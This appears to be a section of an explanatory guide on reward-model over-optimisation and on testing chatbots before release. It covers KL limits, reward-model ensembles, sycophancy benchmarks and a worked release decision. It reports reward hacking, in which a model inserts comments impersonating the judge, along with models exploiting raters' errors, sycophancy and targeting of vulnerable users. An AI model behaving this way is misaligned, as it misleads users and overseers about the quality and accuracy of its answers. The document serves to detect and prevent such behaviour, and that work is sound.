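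The researchers tested the part of the formula that concerns M, using 1,000 prompts from Arena users, a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of voters, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted the results closely, even when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. Developers can use it to scale a limit that already works, but not to set the first one, because the right constant depends on how well votes on one prompt carry over to others. The noise depended only on how close the two answers were in quality, so the test did not cover errors that most voters share. Extra votes do not justify training harder when such errors are present.

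A limit on KL divergence that suits one optimisation method may be quite wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n sampling does to achieve the same improvement.

A limit on the average KL divergence also gives little protection on narrow subjects. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 concerns ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs, and training raises the share of false answers to those prompts from 1% to 99%. The KL divergence on those prompts is about 4.5, but they add only 0.0009 to the average over all prompts, which a developer monitoring that average would not notice.

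A more direct method is to stop training early based on a trusted measure. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model, tests it on questions with known answers, and stops when accuracy levels off or starts to fall, even if the reward is still rising. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner, so it gave no better trade-off. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

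The developer should keep a separate set of questions for the final test. If it uses one set to pick the best of 50 saved copies of the model, that copy's score on the set is partly luck. The final test also needs enough questions on the risky subjects to show a change.

Much of this can be done before training starts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the effect of any β from a sample of the starting model's answers, using each answer's reward and its score on the trusted measure. The developer weights each answer by exp(reward/β) and compares the weighted average score with the ordinary average. If experts have already graded a few thousand sampled answers, this takes almost no extra work, but the estimate becomes unreliable at a low β, where a few answers have most of the weight. It also does not account for tricks that appear only during training, such as the comments impersonating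 the judge that one of Google DeepMind's models learned to insert in its solutions.

Collecting new votes on the partly trained model and retraining the reward model can extend the useful range of optimisation, because the reward model then learns about the strange answers. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that models and their evaluators often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. New votes from the same visitors will also contain the same errors about drug interactions.

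### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same votes give similar scores to ordinary answers but often give different scores to unusual ones. A developer can train several and distrust any answer whose scores differ widely. For example, five reward models might each give the careful answer about ibuprofen 0.5, but give the false answer 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| How the scores combine | Careful answer | False answer |
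|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With averaging, one faulty reward model can determine the result, which the other two methods prevent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three methods with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods prevented over-optimisation when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality, again measured by the score from a larger reward model.

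Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and were less optimistic. Groups of reward models worked better if each member came from a separate pretraining run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. But every member could still make the same mistake. Models trained to write good summaries made them too long, those trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and assistants overused stock formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that averaging many reward models removes unbiased errors but leaves shared ones.

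Reward models trained on public votes will agree on a false answer if they all learned it from a mistaken majority. A developer could add a reward model trained only on experts' judgements to the ensemble. Its disagreements with the other models would show the subjects on which voters and experts disagree.

### Why an A/B test can miss the fault

An A/B test is little help if it relies on the same user judgement as the training, as the GPT-4o update showed, because it measures the sum of quality and error. In the best-of-16 examples, the score rose by 2.50 when quality improved by 1.25, and by 2.85 when quality fell by 0.22. A test with a billion users would measure this sum almost perfectly but could not separate quality from error.

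Waiting longer helps only if users eventually discover the error. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should catch flattery that users tire of, but the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment who were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot might have reported high satisfaction for months.

A/B tests remain useful for finding out whether people like a model. The developer needs other tests to find out why.

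### Testing the trained model

The most important comparison is between the gain in ratings and the change in accuracy, as judged against an answer key or by experts who follow the audit procedure described earlier. Both versions of the model should answer the same questions so that the comparison can focus on the answers that changed, since most will not. If ratings rise and accuracy holds steady, the model may simply have become clearer or more pleasant, but if ratings rise most on the subjects where accuracy falls, it is probably exploiting the raters' mistakes.

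To test whether the model has become harder to judge, the developer can have a second group of people rate both versions' answers to a set of questions. The developer has the answer key, but the raters don't see it, and the developer counts how many wrong answers they accept. Suppose each version gets 70 of 100 questions right and raters accept 90% of the right answers. If they accept 40% of the old version's wrong answers and 60% of the new one's, approval rises from 75% to 81% with no change in accuracy. Wen and colleagues found a similar increase in the share of wrong answers accepted in their reading experiment.

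To test for sycophancy, developers usually ask the model a question neutrally, then ask it again with a hint of what the user believes. If the model warns about ibuprofen in the neutral version but reassures a user who hopes it is safe, it has the relevant information and is leaving it out. Developers should also test how the model responds when the user pushes back. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often after the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

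SycoDrift, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues published in October 2026, is a more demanding test. It has 3,298 prompts in which a user makes a doubtful claim about facts, morals, themselves, their own work or the nature of AI. An AI grader decides whether the reply agreed when it should have objected, and it matched people's verdicts on about 92% of the examples they checked. Among 14 models, none of them newer than early 2026, the rate of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.18% to 47.9%. Three of the findings affect how developers should test:

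- Putting a short profile of the user before the prompt raised the rate by 7 points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o mini. A test without the product's memory features will therefore make the model look better than it is.
- The rate averaged 34% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it.
- Sycophancy can build up slowly. The researchers trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness. The difference in inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. A short trial run would have missed most of it.

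They had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, so the size of the effect is not typical. Still, the effect shows that replacing visitors with an AI judge is no guarantee against flattery. None of the claims in SycoDrift is labelled "valid", so a model that disputed everything could get an excellent score. Developers should add prompts in which the user is right.

Testing for deception requires tasks where the developer can check the model's account of its own work. For example, the developer can ask for a code fix when the test suite cannot run, then compare the model's report with the log. The developer can also ask the model for sources and open them to check its account.

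Vulnerable users need separate tests, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target them while average behaviour barely changed. Clinicians can help write long test conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, self-harm or addiction, since a single prompt may not reveal much. These tests also need many conversations, because even if 300 produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At Meta, training on hearts had its largest effect on role-play, relationship support and companionship, so it is sensible to test those uses.

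### Release rules since April 2025

Tests protect users only if a bad result can stop a release. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. On 2 May 2025, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to hold a model back, even if the only evidence is an indirect measurement or its testers' opinion and the A/B test results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

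The rule about testers' opinions matters most, because OpenAI had a warning of that kind in April and launched anyway. But the announcement set no thresholds and left the decision to the company, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch.

Sycophancy tests have become more open since then. xAI reports sycophancy rates in its model cards, and Meta's researchers have published the code for their study. Publication makes it possible to compare models, but it doesn't by itself prevent the release of a more sycophantic one. xAI released Grok 4.1 with a higher sycophancy rate than its predecessor. Someone judging a developer should therefore ask what test result would block a release, who can enforce the block, and whether a release has ever been blocked.

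### A release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a new version of its chatbot, giving thumbs-up data a weight of 0.1. The developer wrote down its limits before seeing any results.

| Measure | Current version | New version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices between the two | 46% | 54% | At least 50% |
| Accuracy on 2,000 questions | 84% | 81% | Fall of 1 point |
| Accuracy on the 400 medical questions among them | 82% | 74% | Fall of 2 points |
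| Inappropriate agreement | 14% | 19% | No clear increase |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 40% | 52% | No clear increase |

The fall in accuracy is too large to be chance. The new version got 160 questions wrong that the current one got right, and 100 right that the current one got wrong. The margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(160 + 100) ≈ 32 questions

The net loss is 60 questions, or 3 points, give or take 1.6. On the medical questions the loss is 8 points, give or take about 4.

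Users' preference for the new version is a poor reason to accept a 3-point drop in accuracy, because their approval is partly a result of the fault. If raters accept 90% of right answers from either version, approval rises from 82.0% to 82.8% even though accuracy has fallen, because they now believe more of the wrong answers. The harm grows both because more answers are wrong and because raters believe a larger share of them. If raters are as easily misled on medicine as on everything else, the share of medical answers that are both wrong and believed rises from 7.2% (18% × 40%) to 13.5% (26% × 52%). For every million medical questions, another 63,000 people would believe a false answer.

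The developer should not release this version. It can go back to an earlier saved copy from the same run, or train again with less weight on the thumbs ratings. Suppose it halves the weight to 0.05 and tests the result on 2,000 fresh questions. Users choose the new version 52% of the time, and sycophancy is back to its old level. The new version gets 118 questions wrong that the old model got right, and 114 right that the old model got wrong, a net fall of 0.2 points.

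That looks safe, but the margin of error is 1.5 points, so the true fall could be as large as 1.7, over the limit. Narrowing the margin to 0.8 would take about 7,200 questions. Experts spending four minutes on each answer would need 960 hours to grade both versions, so most of those questions should come with answer keys. Testing against the medical limit requires a separate set of several thousand questions, because a fall of 2 points cannot be reliably detected with 400. The current version stays in service until those results are in.
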